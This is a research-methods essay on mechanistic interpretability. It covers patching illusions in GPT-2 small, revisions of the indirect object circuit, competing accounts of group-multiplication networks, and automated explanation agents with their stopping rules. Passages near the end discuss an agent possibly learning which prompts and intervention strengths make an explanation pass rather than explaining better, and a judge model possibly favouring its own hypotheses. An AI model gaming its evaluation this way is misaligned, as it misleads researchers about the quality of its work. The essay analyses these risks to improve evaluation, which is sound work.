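Their simplest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs

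$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first hidden value changes with the input but cannot affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries $x$ through the network.

Suppose the interpreter patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. Before the patch, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). The two inputs differ by 4 in $h_1$ and not at all in $h_2$, but the patch adds 2 to each, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the direction carried $x$, even though neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ contributes to the output in an ordinary run.

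Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and looked for it in GPT-2 small. They chose an MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task. Using distributed alignment search, they still found a direction in that layer that seemed to encode which name comes first. They found a second direction in the residual stream after the same layer. All earlier information at that position must pass through the residual stream at this point.

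They patched each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. They then removed the part of the direction that downstream components cannot read. This part is easy to identify for the MLP, because the layer has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. For the residual stream, they removed the part that the name movers do not read. In the table, a reduction of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer prefers the right name.

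| What they patched | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the unreadable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the unreadable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

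The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the part of it that cannot influence the output, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect and was close to the direction that most changes the name movers' attention.

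Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject both the test and the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the test to $h_3$ in the toy network, the value that everyone agrees carries $x$. Removing the unreadable part leaves only 20% of the effect, so the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8. The test would therefore reject a correct explanation.

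This objection depends on whether the interpreter rescales what is left of the direction to length 1. With rescaling, which the definition of a patch requires, the output is 5 again, but the illusory direction also passes with an output of 5. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than $h_3$ does. Either way, the test cannot show which direction is illusory in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because one could redefine the hidden values to swap the two directions' roles. Their case for an illusion is stronger in GPT-2, where such a redefinition would mix activations from different components.

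Wu, Geiger and colleagues also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak, since the MLP patch switched only 4.2% of answers. They would read this as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components share the signal, so a component that moves the logit difference by nearly half would still be significant. The two sides also disagree about what a patch should reveal. Wu, Geiger and colleagues consider a hidden pathway a real fact about the network, which is reasonable for someone who wants to control the model. But an explanation of the target behaviour has to describe what the network does without the patch.

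Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examine why learned directions so often have larger effects than the whole states that contain them. They prove that, as a first approximation, the effects of a direction $d$ and of everything perpendicular to it add up to the effect $G$ of patching the whole state:

$$G \approx e(d) + e(\text{rest})$$

A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest of the state pushes the output back. For the MLP in GPT-2 small, the direction's effect is 46.7% and the whole's is roughly −8%, so the rest would have to contribute about −55%. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to how researchers train the direction. The usual training objective keeps increasing with the size of the effect, so training tends to find directions whose effects the rest of the state normally cancels. When they instead trained the direction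 to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared at the last state before the output, across fourteen models.

A direction can still be useful if patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole state. Patching the residual-stream direction also had a larger effect, by 17 points, but there is separate evidence that the name movers read that direction. Whole-state patching is also an imperfect reference inside the network, because patching a single position may have little effect when other positions still hold the original information.

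Similar problems may affect other methods. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined patching along an average difference, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differ from one another. This is a reason to repeat a surprising result with another type of intervention, though it does not show that any particular result is wrong.

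### The indirect object circuit on altered prompts

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the indirect object circuit on sentences where its stated algorithm should fail. They inserted "Mary was happy" before the final clause, so that Mary's and John's names each appeared twice. In another version, they also added "Mary sat on a bench".

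An algorithm that discards every repeated name has no name left to answer with in either version. For three mentions of Mary, Nainani and colleagues predicted more specifically that the circuit would suppress the most frequent name and answer "John". This prediction assumes that the circuit counts repetitions, which the original algorithm does not do.

GPT-2 small still gave Mary a higher probability than the other name when the prompt mentioned her twice, with about 89% of the two names' combined probability. The circuit favoured Mary more strongly than the full model did. The table gives the average logit differences on 200 prompts of each type for the model, the circuit and a revised circuit that Nainani and colleagues found later.

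| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit | Revised circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | Not needed |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the new sentences, the model's preference weakened with each extra mention, but the circuit's did not. The circuit's score was 1.29 times the model's with two mentions and 2.59 times with three. An interpreter who checked only whether the circuit gives the right answer might have missed this difference and concluded that the circuit works on these sentences.

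The cause was the mean ablation that isolates the circuit, which also removes any connection carrying information from a word the original analysis had found unimportant. The original sentences had no second Mary, so the circuit had no connection from that position to the heads that detect repetition. During the test, these heads could detect only the repetition of John, and the circuit always suppressed that name. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after the label for the second mention of the subject. One S-inhibition head attended about equally to the second John and the second Mary in the full model, but more than twice as much to John in the isolated circuit.

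They therefore restored the connections from the second Mary to the five heads that detect repeated names or pass on information about them. This added 10 connections to the original 110 and brought the circuit's score to 0.77 of the model's. For three mentions, they added another 10 connections, and the score was 0.79. They repeated the search with path patching and found that the same heads mattered. Signals from the second Mary pushed the answer away from "Mary", which fits the model's weaker preference.

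Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, because all 26 heads stay and mostly keep their functions. The list of heads does generalise, but the original algorithm has to change from "discard every repeated name" to something like "suppress each repeated name to some degree". The disagreement showed that the account of the behaviour was too narrow, and it also revealed an artefact of the test.

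The revised circuit does not explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Some S-inhibition heads still attended mostly to John in the full model, which partly explains the choice. Nainani and colleagues also found that the model and the circuit did better when Mary came first, and that one previous token head attended mainly to whichever name came first. They suggest that the choice may start with this head. But information from this head helps the circuit detect and suppress a repeated name, so more attention to Mary should weaken the preference for her, which does not fit the higher scores when she came first. They leave a fuller study of this step to future work.

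The added connections have weaker support than the diagnosis, because Nainani and colleagues selected them by how well they matched the model on the same kinds of sentence. A better test would use sentences that repeat a third name, such as Susan. The revised account predicts that the heads will also suppress Susan, and that the isolated circuit won't reproduce this until it includes the connections from the second mention of her name.

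### Networks trained on group multiplication

In this dispute, researchers proposed different algorithms to explain the same kind of network. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on the multiplication table of a group, so that a network given the elements $x$ and $y$ should output their product $xy$. A group is a set with a rule for combining its elements, in which every element can be undone. One group they used consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where multiplying two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other.

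In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda claimed that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign each element of a group a matrix $\rho$, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. An irreducible representation is an assignment that cannot be split into smaller ones. On this account, the network computes $\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(xy)$ and then scores each candidate answer $z$ by

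$$\text{tr}\left(\rho(xyz^{-1})\right)$$

where tr is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal and $z^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $z$. The score is highest for the right answer. The main evidence was that the weights of each neuron were a combination of the entries of one such representation.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a mechanism closer to elimination. It reported that a neuron's weights were nearly constant on certain subsets of the group, called cosets. With five objects, a typical neuron's activity depends on whether the product of two rearrangements moves, say, object 2 to position 5. If it does, the neuron's two inputs cancel and it stays inactive. Otherwise the neuron becomes active and favours the candidate answers that do not make that move. Many such neurons together could rule out every wrong answer.

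In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found both patterns in all the networks they examined, so the observations were compatible and the conflict was about how the neurons work together. The matrix account did not explain how the hidden neurons, which can only add their inputs and replace negative sums with zero, multiply two matrices. The coset account did not specify which of many possible weights the network would learn, and some of these would give wrong answers.

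Interventions could not settle the dispute either. Stander, Yu and colleagues had altered the networks and got results consistent with the coset account. But when Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network where they knew the account could not hold, the results went in the same direction. The success of the original interventions was therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although failure could have counted against it.

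What helped was to look more closely at the weights. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues discovered that the matrices act on a small set of vectors $B$ by rearranging them. For five objects, the simplest such set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each rearrangement of the objects rearranges the vectors in the same way. The network has at least one neuron for each pair of vectors, $b$ and $b'$. Together, these neurons score a candidate answer by

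$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b' \in B} b^\top \rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b' \;\text{ReLU}\left[a^\top(b - b')\right]$$

where $a$ is a fixed vector and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The element $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ does nothing exactly when $z = xy$, so the score depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer. When $b$ and $b'$ are the same vector, the ReLU is zero. This removes the terms that would count most heavily against the right answer, and for some representations Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proved that the right answer always scores highest.

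The new account explains both earlier observations. If a neuron has the form it describes, the neuron's weights come from a single representation, and they are constant on certain cosets because some rearrangements leave a given vector in place. Conversely, any set of weights with both properties must have this form. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues kept the earlier researchers' observations but replaced their incomplete accounts of how the neurons combine.

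Their account also explains why the networks in Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's 2023 results learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest suitable set has 5 vectors for the first and 10 for the second, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Ranking this group's representations by how often networks learn them gives the same order as ranking them by set size, smallest first.

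The account does not cover every network, though. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used each explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for 100 networks. With their own explanation, the guarantee was at least 95% for 45 networks and 0% for about half. With the coset explanation, it was 0% for every network, but they caution that a poor guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, since the way they turned it into a calculation may have been too pessimistic. They found that many of the networks their own account failed to cover lacked some of the pairs of vectors or did not use the same $a$ throughout.

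### What separates a revision from a rescue

An interpreter can almost always change an explanation to fit a failed test. Suppose a circuit predicts the model's answers on 90 of 100 prompts. The interpreter could add that the circuit does not apply to the other 10, which removes every error but doesn't help predict whether the circuit will apply to a new prompt. Or they might notice that all 10 contain a name that the tokenizer splits in two, and propose that the name movers cannot copy such names. This revision is worth testing because it makes two predictions that could be wrong, that other split names will also cause failures and that ordinary names in the same sentences will not.

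A revised explanation is acceptable if it predicts a result that the old one did not, and if the prediction holds on data not used to form the revision. It must also account for what the old explanation predicted correctly, or explain why those successes were misleading.

Adding connections to an isolated circuit usually brings it closer to the full model, so a better score may only reflect the circuit's size. To check this, the interpreter can compare the revised circuit with circuits that gained the same number of random connections, then test them all on new prompts. Nainani and colleagues made a related comparison when they tried connections from other words. Those from the second Mary brought the score closest to the model's, which supports their choice of position but doesn't replace a test on new sentences.

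Blaming the intervention is also a revision and must meet the same standard. If the interpreter attributes a small drop to self-repair, some later component must have changed its contribution by about the missing amount, and holding that component fixed should produce the full drop. The correction must also apply to favourable results, so an interpreter who rejects zero ablation after a failed test should use another method to repeat any successful tests that relied on it.

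By this standard, the vectors that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found are a stronger revision than the extra connections in the indirect object circuit. An earlier study had reported the order in which networks favour representations, and the vectors explain that order without any adjustment. The researchers did not derive the vectors from this result, but they already knew about it, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

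### When to narrow, redescribe or give up

Narrowing the scope is reasonable when the failures share a feature that the interpreter can recognise without running the failed test. For the group networks, the interpreter can check the weights for missing pairs of vectors before calculating any guarantee. The average guarantee was 91.7% among the 55 networks without a visible defect, compared with 50.4% for all 100. The narrower claim still needs to hold on new examples, since Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found the defects by studying failures. It also has to remain useful. An account of half the networks can show how networks may learn multiplication, but it is of little help to someone who needs to understand a network in the other half.

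Changing the level of description makes more sense when the parts have no stable role but a combination of them does, or the reverse. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* suggests testing the levels on either side of the current one. If a single neuron seems to carry some information, the interpreter can check whether the rest of the population also carries it. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read task information from the population after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to it. If a whole population seems to be responsible, a few units may be enough. In the group networks, single neurons supported both earlier accounts, but the relations between neurons revealed the algorithm.

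The interpreter should give up an explanation when its distinctive prediction fails on inputs within its scope, under several interventions unlikely to share an artefact, and no revision predicts anything new. A good candidate for rejection is the claim that the MLP layer in GPT-2 small sends the name movers information about which name comes first. Patching the whole layer did not produce the predicted change, and the learned direction lost most of its effect when the part that cannot reach the output was removed. Another part of the layer could be cancelling the signal, but then the layer would contribute almost nothing to the behaviour it was supposed to explain. The wider claim that GPT-2 small passes on information about name order does not depend on this layer, and the residual-stream evidence still supports it.

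## Automated test-and-revise loops and their stopping rules

Several research groups now have language-model agents run the loop of hypothesis, test and revision. Developers have to write down a stopping rule for the agent rather than rely on a feeling that an explanation is good enough, so others can examine the rule. Most of these agents explain one feature or component at a time, so they repeat the loop hundreds of times, and we can see how often a rule leads to an explanation being accepted.

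### Three linked hypotheses in DAFI

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent that explains features from sparse autoencoders. Many earlier automated methods described either the text that activates a feature or the words it makes more likely. The two can differ. In the paper's running example, a feature activates on "cat" and "kitten", but amplifying it makes the model favour "cute" and "lovely".

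DAFI therefore proposes three hypotheses about each feature:

- The input hypothesis describes the text that activates the feature, such as mentions of cats.
- The output hypothesis describes the tokens that become more likely when the agent amplifies the feature, such as affectionate words.
- The functional hypothesis connects the two. Here it might be that mentions of cats push the model towards affectionate language.

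To test the input hypothesis, a language model writes a set of prompts $P$ that should activate the feature and a set of close neighbours $B$ that should not, such as sentences about dogs. If $f(x)$ is the feature's activation on prompt $x$ and $\tau$ is a threshold, the two input measures are

$$\text{Act} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \mathbf{1}[f(x) > \tau] \qquad \text{Bnd} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \mathbf{1}[f(x) \le \tau]$$

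Act is the share of the first set that activates the feature, and Bnd is the share of the second set that leaves it inactive. The input score is their harmonic mean, which falls sharply if either is low:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Act} \cdot \text{Bnd}}{\text{Act} + \text{Bnd}}$$

A hypothesis must score at least 0.8 on both measures to pass. For example, one with an Act of 1.0 and a Bnd of 0.7 fails, even though its input score is 0.82.

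For the output hypothesis, the agent amplifies the feature in text that already activates it and records the change $\Delta(v)$ in the logit of each token $v$. It keeps the 30 largest increases, $T^+$, and the 30 largest decreases, $T^-$. A language model then judges which of these tokens fit the hypothesis, with $a_v = 1$ for a token that fits and 0 otherwise. The output score is

$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{v \in T^+} a_v \Delta(v) - \sum_{v \in T^-} a_v |\Delta(v)|}{\sum_{v \in T^+} \Delta(v)}$$

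and the pass mark is 0.5. Suppose that amplifying the cat feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and an unrelated token by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 2.4. The hypothesis "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase and scores 0.83. The vaguer hypothesis "words that describe animals" also covers "fierce", so it loses 0.4 and fails with 0.43. An early version of the score counted only the increases, and Liu and colleagues found that it was easy to game, because a vague hypothesis could cover every token.

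A language model, rather than a formula, scores the functional hypothesis. It reads all three hypotheses and the evidence, then rates the functional hypothesis from 1 (no supported relation) to 5 (a strong and specific relation). A score of 4 or higher passes.

### How DAFI repairs a hypothesis and when it stops

DAFI accepts an explanation only if all three hypotheses pass, which is a joint criterion. The loop works as follows:

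1. Propose the three hypotheses and score them.
2. If all three pass, stop.
3. Otherwise, choose the smallest repair that the evidence supports.
4. Rerun the steps that the repair affects and keep the other evidence.
5. If no score improves, try another kind of repair or stop.
6. Stop after ten rounds at the latest and return the best set of hypotheses from any round.

The repair depends on which test failed.

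| Failure | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that should activate the feature do not | The prompts lack the real trigger | Narrow the hypothesis to the observed tokens and write new prompts |
| Neighbouring prompts activate the feature too | The hypothesis is too broad | Add exclusions and write harder neighbours |
| The output score is low | The description misses promoted tokens or covers suppressed ones | Look at more tokens, change the prompts for the intervention, or revise the description |
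| The functional score is low | The connection is wrong or lacks evidence | Rewrite the connection, or change the context, position or strength of the intervention |
| One score rises and another falls | The repair had a side effect | Go back to the best earlier version, then try another kind of repair or stop |

A human interpreter would diagnose a disagreement in much the same way. But several of these repairs change the test as well as the hypothesis. When the agent rewrites the prompts or strengthens an intervention, it may be correcting a bad test or finding the one setting in which a poor hypothesis passes.

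### What DAFI found

Liu and colleagues ran DAFI on 250 features from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. On the first attempt, 20 features (8%) passed all three tests, and by the end 200 (80%) had passed. The agent took 2.9 rounds per feature on average, and only 8 features reached the ten-round limit. Since 50 features never passed, the agent must have stopped before the limit on at least 42 of them.

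The team also recalculated the results with other pass marks. The table shows the share of features that pass everything when only the output score's pass mark changes.

| Pass mark for output | First attempts | Final explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.2% | 80.8% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.6 | 4.4% | 62.8% |

Lowering the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.4 adds almost no final explanations, while raising it to 0.6 cuts the pass rate by 17 percentage points. The first attempts show no such jump. Many final scores lie just above 0.5 because DAFI stops as soon as all the scores are high enough. These explanations aren't necessarily wrong, and an agent with a target of 0.6 might have worked longer and reached it. But the 80% pass rate partly reflects the stopping threshold the developers chose.

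The most informative result concerns the 215 features whose input and output hypotheses both passed. The team sorted them by how the two meanings relate.

| Relation | Share | Text that activates the feature | Tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent (same meaning) | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Shift (different but connected meanings) | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
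| Break (no established connection) | 7.0% | "progress" and related words | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The two meanings therefore differ for 70.7% of these features, and an interpreter who knows only what activates a feature will often mispredict its effect. The exact share is uncertain because a language model sorted the features, with review by the team. When two researchers independently labelled 40 features, they agreed on only 70% of the labels. The categories can be hard to tell apart. For example, a feature that activates on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes" counts as a Shift, although it looks much like the construction example.

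The Breaks show a flaw in DAFI's stopping rule, which can reject a true explanation. Suppose a feature responds to "progress" and promotes British usage, with no meaningful link between the two. An explanation that says this can't pass, because a functional score of 4 requires a clear connection. The 215 features include 15 Breaks, and exactly 15 of the 215 failed the functional test, so these are probably the same features. A rule like this rewards an agent for reporting a connection whether or not one exists. It would be better to let the agent report "no connection found" as a result, with a list of the contexts it tried.

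### Stopping when the best explanation is stable

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, use no pass marks to end their loop. Their system, InterpAgent, keeps several competing hypotheses about a feature. It tests each one on 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not, then ranks the hypotheses on seven measures and averages the ranks. The loop has a limited number of rounds, but it ends early if three conditions hold:

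- The same hypothesis stays at the top in consecutive rounds.
- Its average rank improves by less than 0.5.
- New prompts that should not activate the feature reveal no further counterexamples.

These conditions detect when the search has stopped making progress, not whether the explanation is good. If the agent runs out of new hypotheses, a poor one can still rank first because the others are worse.

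InterpAgent can return more than one explanation. For one feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" did about equally well, and the system reported that the feature has several meanings. Reporting both is more honest than forcing a choice, but a tie could also mean that 24 prompts are too few to separate the two hypotheses. In that case, it would be more accurate to call the result inconclusive.

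Interventions are optional in InterpAgent and by default do not affect the ranking, so an accepted explanation covers what activates a feature but may not cover its effect on the model's output. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando amplified a feature for Spanish language and culture, the model's continuation of "Hello, my name is" changed from Michael at the University of Iowa to Carlos at the University of Costa Rica. This result supports their explanation much better than the activations alone. DAFI's finding that most features promote something other than what activates them is a good reason to require such a test.

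Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared a one-shot explanation, which a language model writes in a single attempt, with hypotheses from four rounds of revision. They say the improvement tends to appear in the first one or two rounds. The table totals their figures for where the top-ranked hypothesis came from.

| Model that wrote the hypotheses | Layer of Gemma-2 | One-shot | Rounds 1 and 2 | Rounds 3 and 4 |
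|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 17 | 16.7% | 38.4% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 20.5% | 42.0% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 21.0% | 45.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17 | 34.0% | 24.0% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 39.1% | 26.7% | 34.3% |

Only the two Gemini runs fit the claim. In the other three, more of the winners came from the last two rounds. The claim could still be true of the size of the improvements, which the figures do not show. A big gain in the first round followed by tiny ones would also produce many late winners.

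These figures don't clearly show that revision even helps. The one-shot explanation is compared with four revised ones, so if all five were equally good, it would win 20% of the time. It won almost exactly that often with Gemini and more often with GPT-4o mini. Claude's 16.7% is 10 wins among 60 features, where equal quality would give 12. However, the revised hypotheses often resemble one another. If they were practically the same, equal quality would give the one-shot explanation half of the wins, and the results would favour revision. It would be fairer to compare the one-shot explanation with only the last hypothesis.

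### Stopping at the first success

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes HYVE, an agent that explains the components of a circuit researchers have already located. For each component, HYVE inspects the activations, proposes a role, designs an intervention to test that role and decides whether the result supports it. It moves on once it finds a supported hypothesis or has tested three. If none of the three is supported, it keeps the last one and marks it as tentative.

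The weak point is that the agent designs its own test. For a network that flagged spam keywords, the agent proposed that an MLP layer did this by combining information from earlier words. It then planned to patch the layer, ablate one of its neurons and look for a drop in performance. Performance could drop whether or not the layer combines anything, so the test could not check the main claim. A test can also fail to run. The agent designed the soundest tests when it used GPT-5.4, but only 52% of its code ran without errors, compared with 93% when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

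Khan and colleagues could check the answers because they used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. The best model put 79% of the 163 components in the right category. The descriptions were less accurate, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. Without the tests, accuracy in describing the whole task fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

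*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that looks for cues an image-recognition model relies on, such as flowers when it recognises a vase. SAIA uses only behavioural tests. To test a candidate cue, it generates images of the object with and without the cue and compares the model's average scores for the two groups. It stops when the averages differ by more than a set threshold. If they don't within ten rounds, it returns the hypothesis that best matched the model's behaviour. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

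Li and colleagues also built ten models that each rely on two cues. SAIA found both cues in four of the five models that needed both, but in only one of the five where either cue was enough. Suppose a model recognises benches that are wooden or on a beach. The agent tests "wooden", sees that wooden benches score much higher than metal ones in a park, and stops. Li and colleagues think that stopping after the first cue is the likely cause of the missed cues. The explanation "wooden" is true but incomplete, for the same reason that a circuit can be faithful while missing a redundant path. A better rule would make the agent look for high-scoring images that lack the proposed cue before it stops.

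### Judging agents by published explanations

Researchers often evaluate such agents by whether they can reproduce published results. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and came to distrust it. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six published circuits, including the indirect object circuit. In each round the agent proposed three to five hypotheses about a component and chose experiments to test them. A run ended when the agent declared a final hypothesis, with no numerical stopping rule. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions.

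The agent did fairly well but no better overall than a one-shot baseline, in which the same model wrote its explanation in one attempt from a fixed set of experimental results. The agent averaged 14 tool calls and 4.5 rounds on each component. The loop may add nothing, or the measure may have missed its benefit. Haklay and colleagues point out that their measure does not assess the quality of the investigation, such as whether the agent tested a hypothesis on new kinds of sentence. The measure is also coarse, because the judge only has to pick one description from a short list. One circuit had only two groups of components, so random choices would be right about half the time.

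The published explanations were not always reliable either. An earlier study labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that accurately reported the head's behaviour would lose marks for disagreeing with the label.

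The agent may also have known the answers in advance. Claude could list the heads of the indirect object circuit and their roles without running any experiments, and GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering them. Haklay and colleagues tested this by mixing the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent did not work from memory alone. Below that level, accuracy barely changed, which could mean that the agent was relying on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise. Khan and colleagues left the indirect object task out of their benchmark because agents might already know the answers.

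As a replacement, Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. They exchange the weights that decide where each head attends (KQ), then separately those that decide what it writes (OV), and measure

$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

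The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change after the exchange. A good grouping puts heads together when the distances between them are small. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groups between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07 on average.

This test avoids memorised answers, but it evaluates only how the agent groups the heads, not how it describes them. If the agent found the right groups but swapped the descriptions of two groups, its score would stay the same. The test also covers only attention heads, and two heads with the same function in different layers may not be interchangeable. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

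### Language models as judges

A language model decides part of the result in all of these evaluations. In DAFI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro both writes and judges the hypotheses, so it may favour its own. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rescore the final explanations from the same evidence. The two models agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions for the output score and 80.4% for the functional score, so about one in five functional verdicts depends on which model judges. Two members of the team also rated 40 features without seeing the scores, and each agreed with DAFI's functional verdict more than 92% of the time.

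Khan and colleagues used two judges and kept the lower score, because they considered it worse to credit a wrong explanation than to undervalue an incomplete one. Using the lower score also makes it harder for a model to benefit from favouring its own explanations. Their judges agreed well with human raters, but had the easier task of comparing each explanation with a known answer. DAFI's judge has to decide whether a connection is convincing without knowing the answer. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence for that task, because people and language models may find the same wrong story plausible.

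### The cost of testing until something passes

A revising agent runs the same risk as an interpreter who tries many explanations on the same data, because a wrong one may eventually pass. If a wrong explanation has a probability $p$ of passing in each of $k$ independent rounds, the probability that the loop accepts one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1$, this is 27% after three rounds and 65% after ten.

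Suppose an agent works on 100 features. It finds the right explanation at once for 50 of them and proposes only wrong ones for the other 50. After one round, it has accepted 50 right explanations and about 5 wrong ones. After ten rounds, it has accepted about 33 wrong ones, so 40% of its accepted explanations are wrong. All the explanations accepted after the first round are wrong, yet they raise the pass rate from 55% to 83%, which could be mistaken for progress.

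Real rounds are not independent. An agent that learns from its failures may move towards the truth, which lowers the risk, but it may also learn what passes the test, which raises it. Nobody knows the value of $p$ for DAFI, because the features have no known correct explanation. Some of the rise from 8% to 80% must be real improvement, since vague first attempts often became more precise, but we can't tell how much.

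The simplest remedy is a single final test on held-back prompts. If a wrong explanation also has a 10% chance of passing this test, the probability of accepting one after ten rounds falls from 65% to 6.5%. An explanation that fails can go back into the loop, but the next final test then needs new prompts. DAFI has no final test of this kind, and its reported scores come from the round that the loop selected as best.

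A second remedy is a fixed error budget. The interpreter sets the total risk of accepting a wrong explanation in advance, such as 5%, and divides it evenly among the rounds. With ten rounds, each test can pass a wrong explanation at most 0.5% of the time. Tests this strict will reject more true explanations unless they use more prompts.

The third remedy is anytime-valid testing, which lets the agent stop whenever it likes. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) uses this approach in POPPER, a system in which language-model agents test a hypothesis through a sequence of experiments. Each experiment yields an e-value, a number that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is false. The agent can multiply the e-values as they come in and accept the hypothesis when

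$$E_t = e_1 \times e_2 \times \cdots \times e_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

If the hypothesis is false, the probability that $E_t$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however many experiments the agent runs.

For example, suppose an explanation predicts whether each new prompt will activate a feature, and the interpreter wants to rule out that it does no better than a coin toss. The interpreter sets the evidence to 1, then multiplies it by 1.5 after every correct prediction and by 0.5 after every wrong one. If the predictions were coin tosses, these multipliers would average to 1, as the method requires. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the evidence must reach 20, and eight correct predictions in a row bring it to 25.6. If a wrong prediction had come before those eight, the evidence would be only 12.8, and the interpreter would need two more correct predictions.

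Under this guarantee, a wrong explanation that is right 70% of the time would still eventually pass, because it beats a coin toss, so the interpreter should compare the explanation with a serious rival. The guarantee also covers only one fixed hypothesis. If the agent revises it, the evidence must start again from 1 on new data, and ten hypotheses with a 5% risk each could add up to a 50% risk. To keep the total at 5%, the interpreter could give each hypothesis a 0.5% risk. The evidence for a hypothesis must then reach 200, which takes 14 correct predictions in a row. POPPER also assumes that the agents' training is independent of the data they analyse. An agent that remembers the indirect object circuit from its training violates this assumption when it tests that circuit.

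### Learning to explain or learning to pass

DAFI also stores each successful revision as a "skill" and combines recurring patterns into general advice for later features. Liu and colleagues let it accumulate skills on 120 features and measured its performance on 50 others. The share of those 50 that passed all three tests rose from 58% to 92%, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.0 to 2.4. Most of the improvement in the pass rate came from the first 20 of the 120 features.

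The higher pass rate could mean that the agent explains features better. For example, it may have learned to check for a specific word form before proposing a broad topic. It could also mean that the agent has learned which prompts and intervention strengths produce a pass, since the skills include advice on both. The 50 features were new, but the tests, pass marks and judge were the same, so either kind of learning would raise the pass rate.

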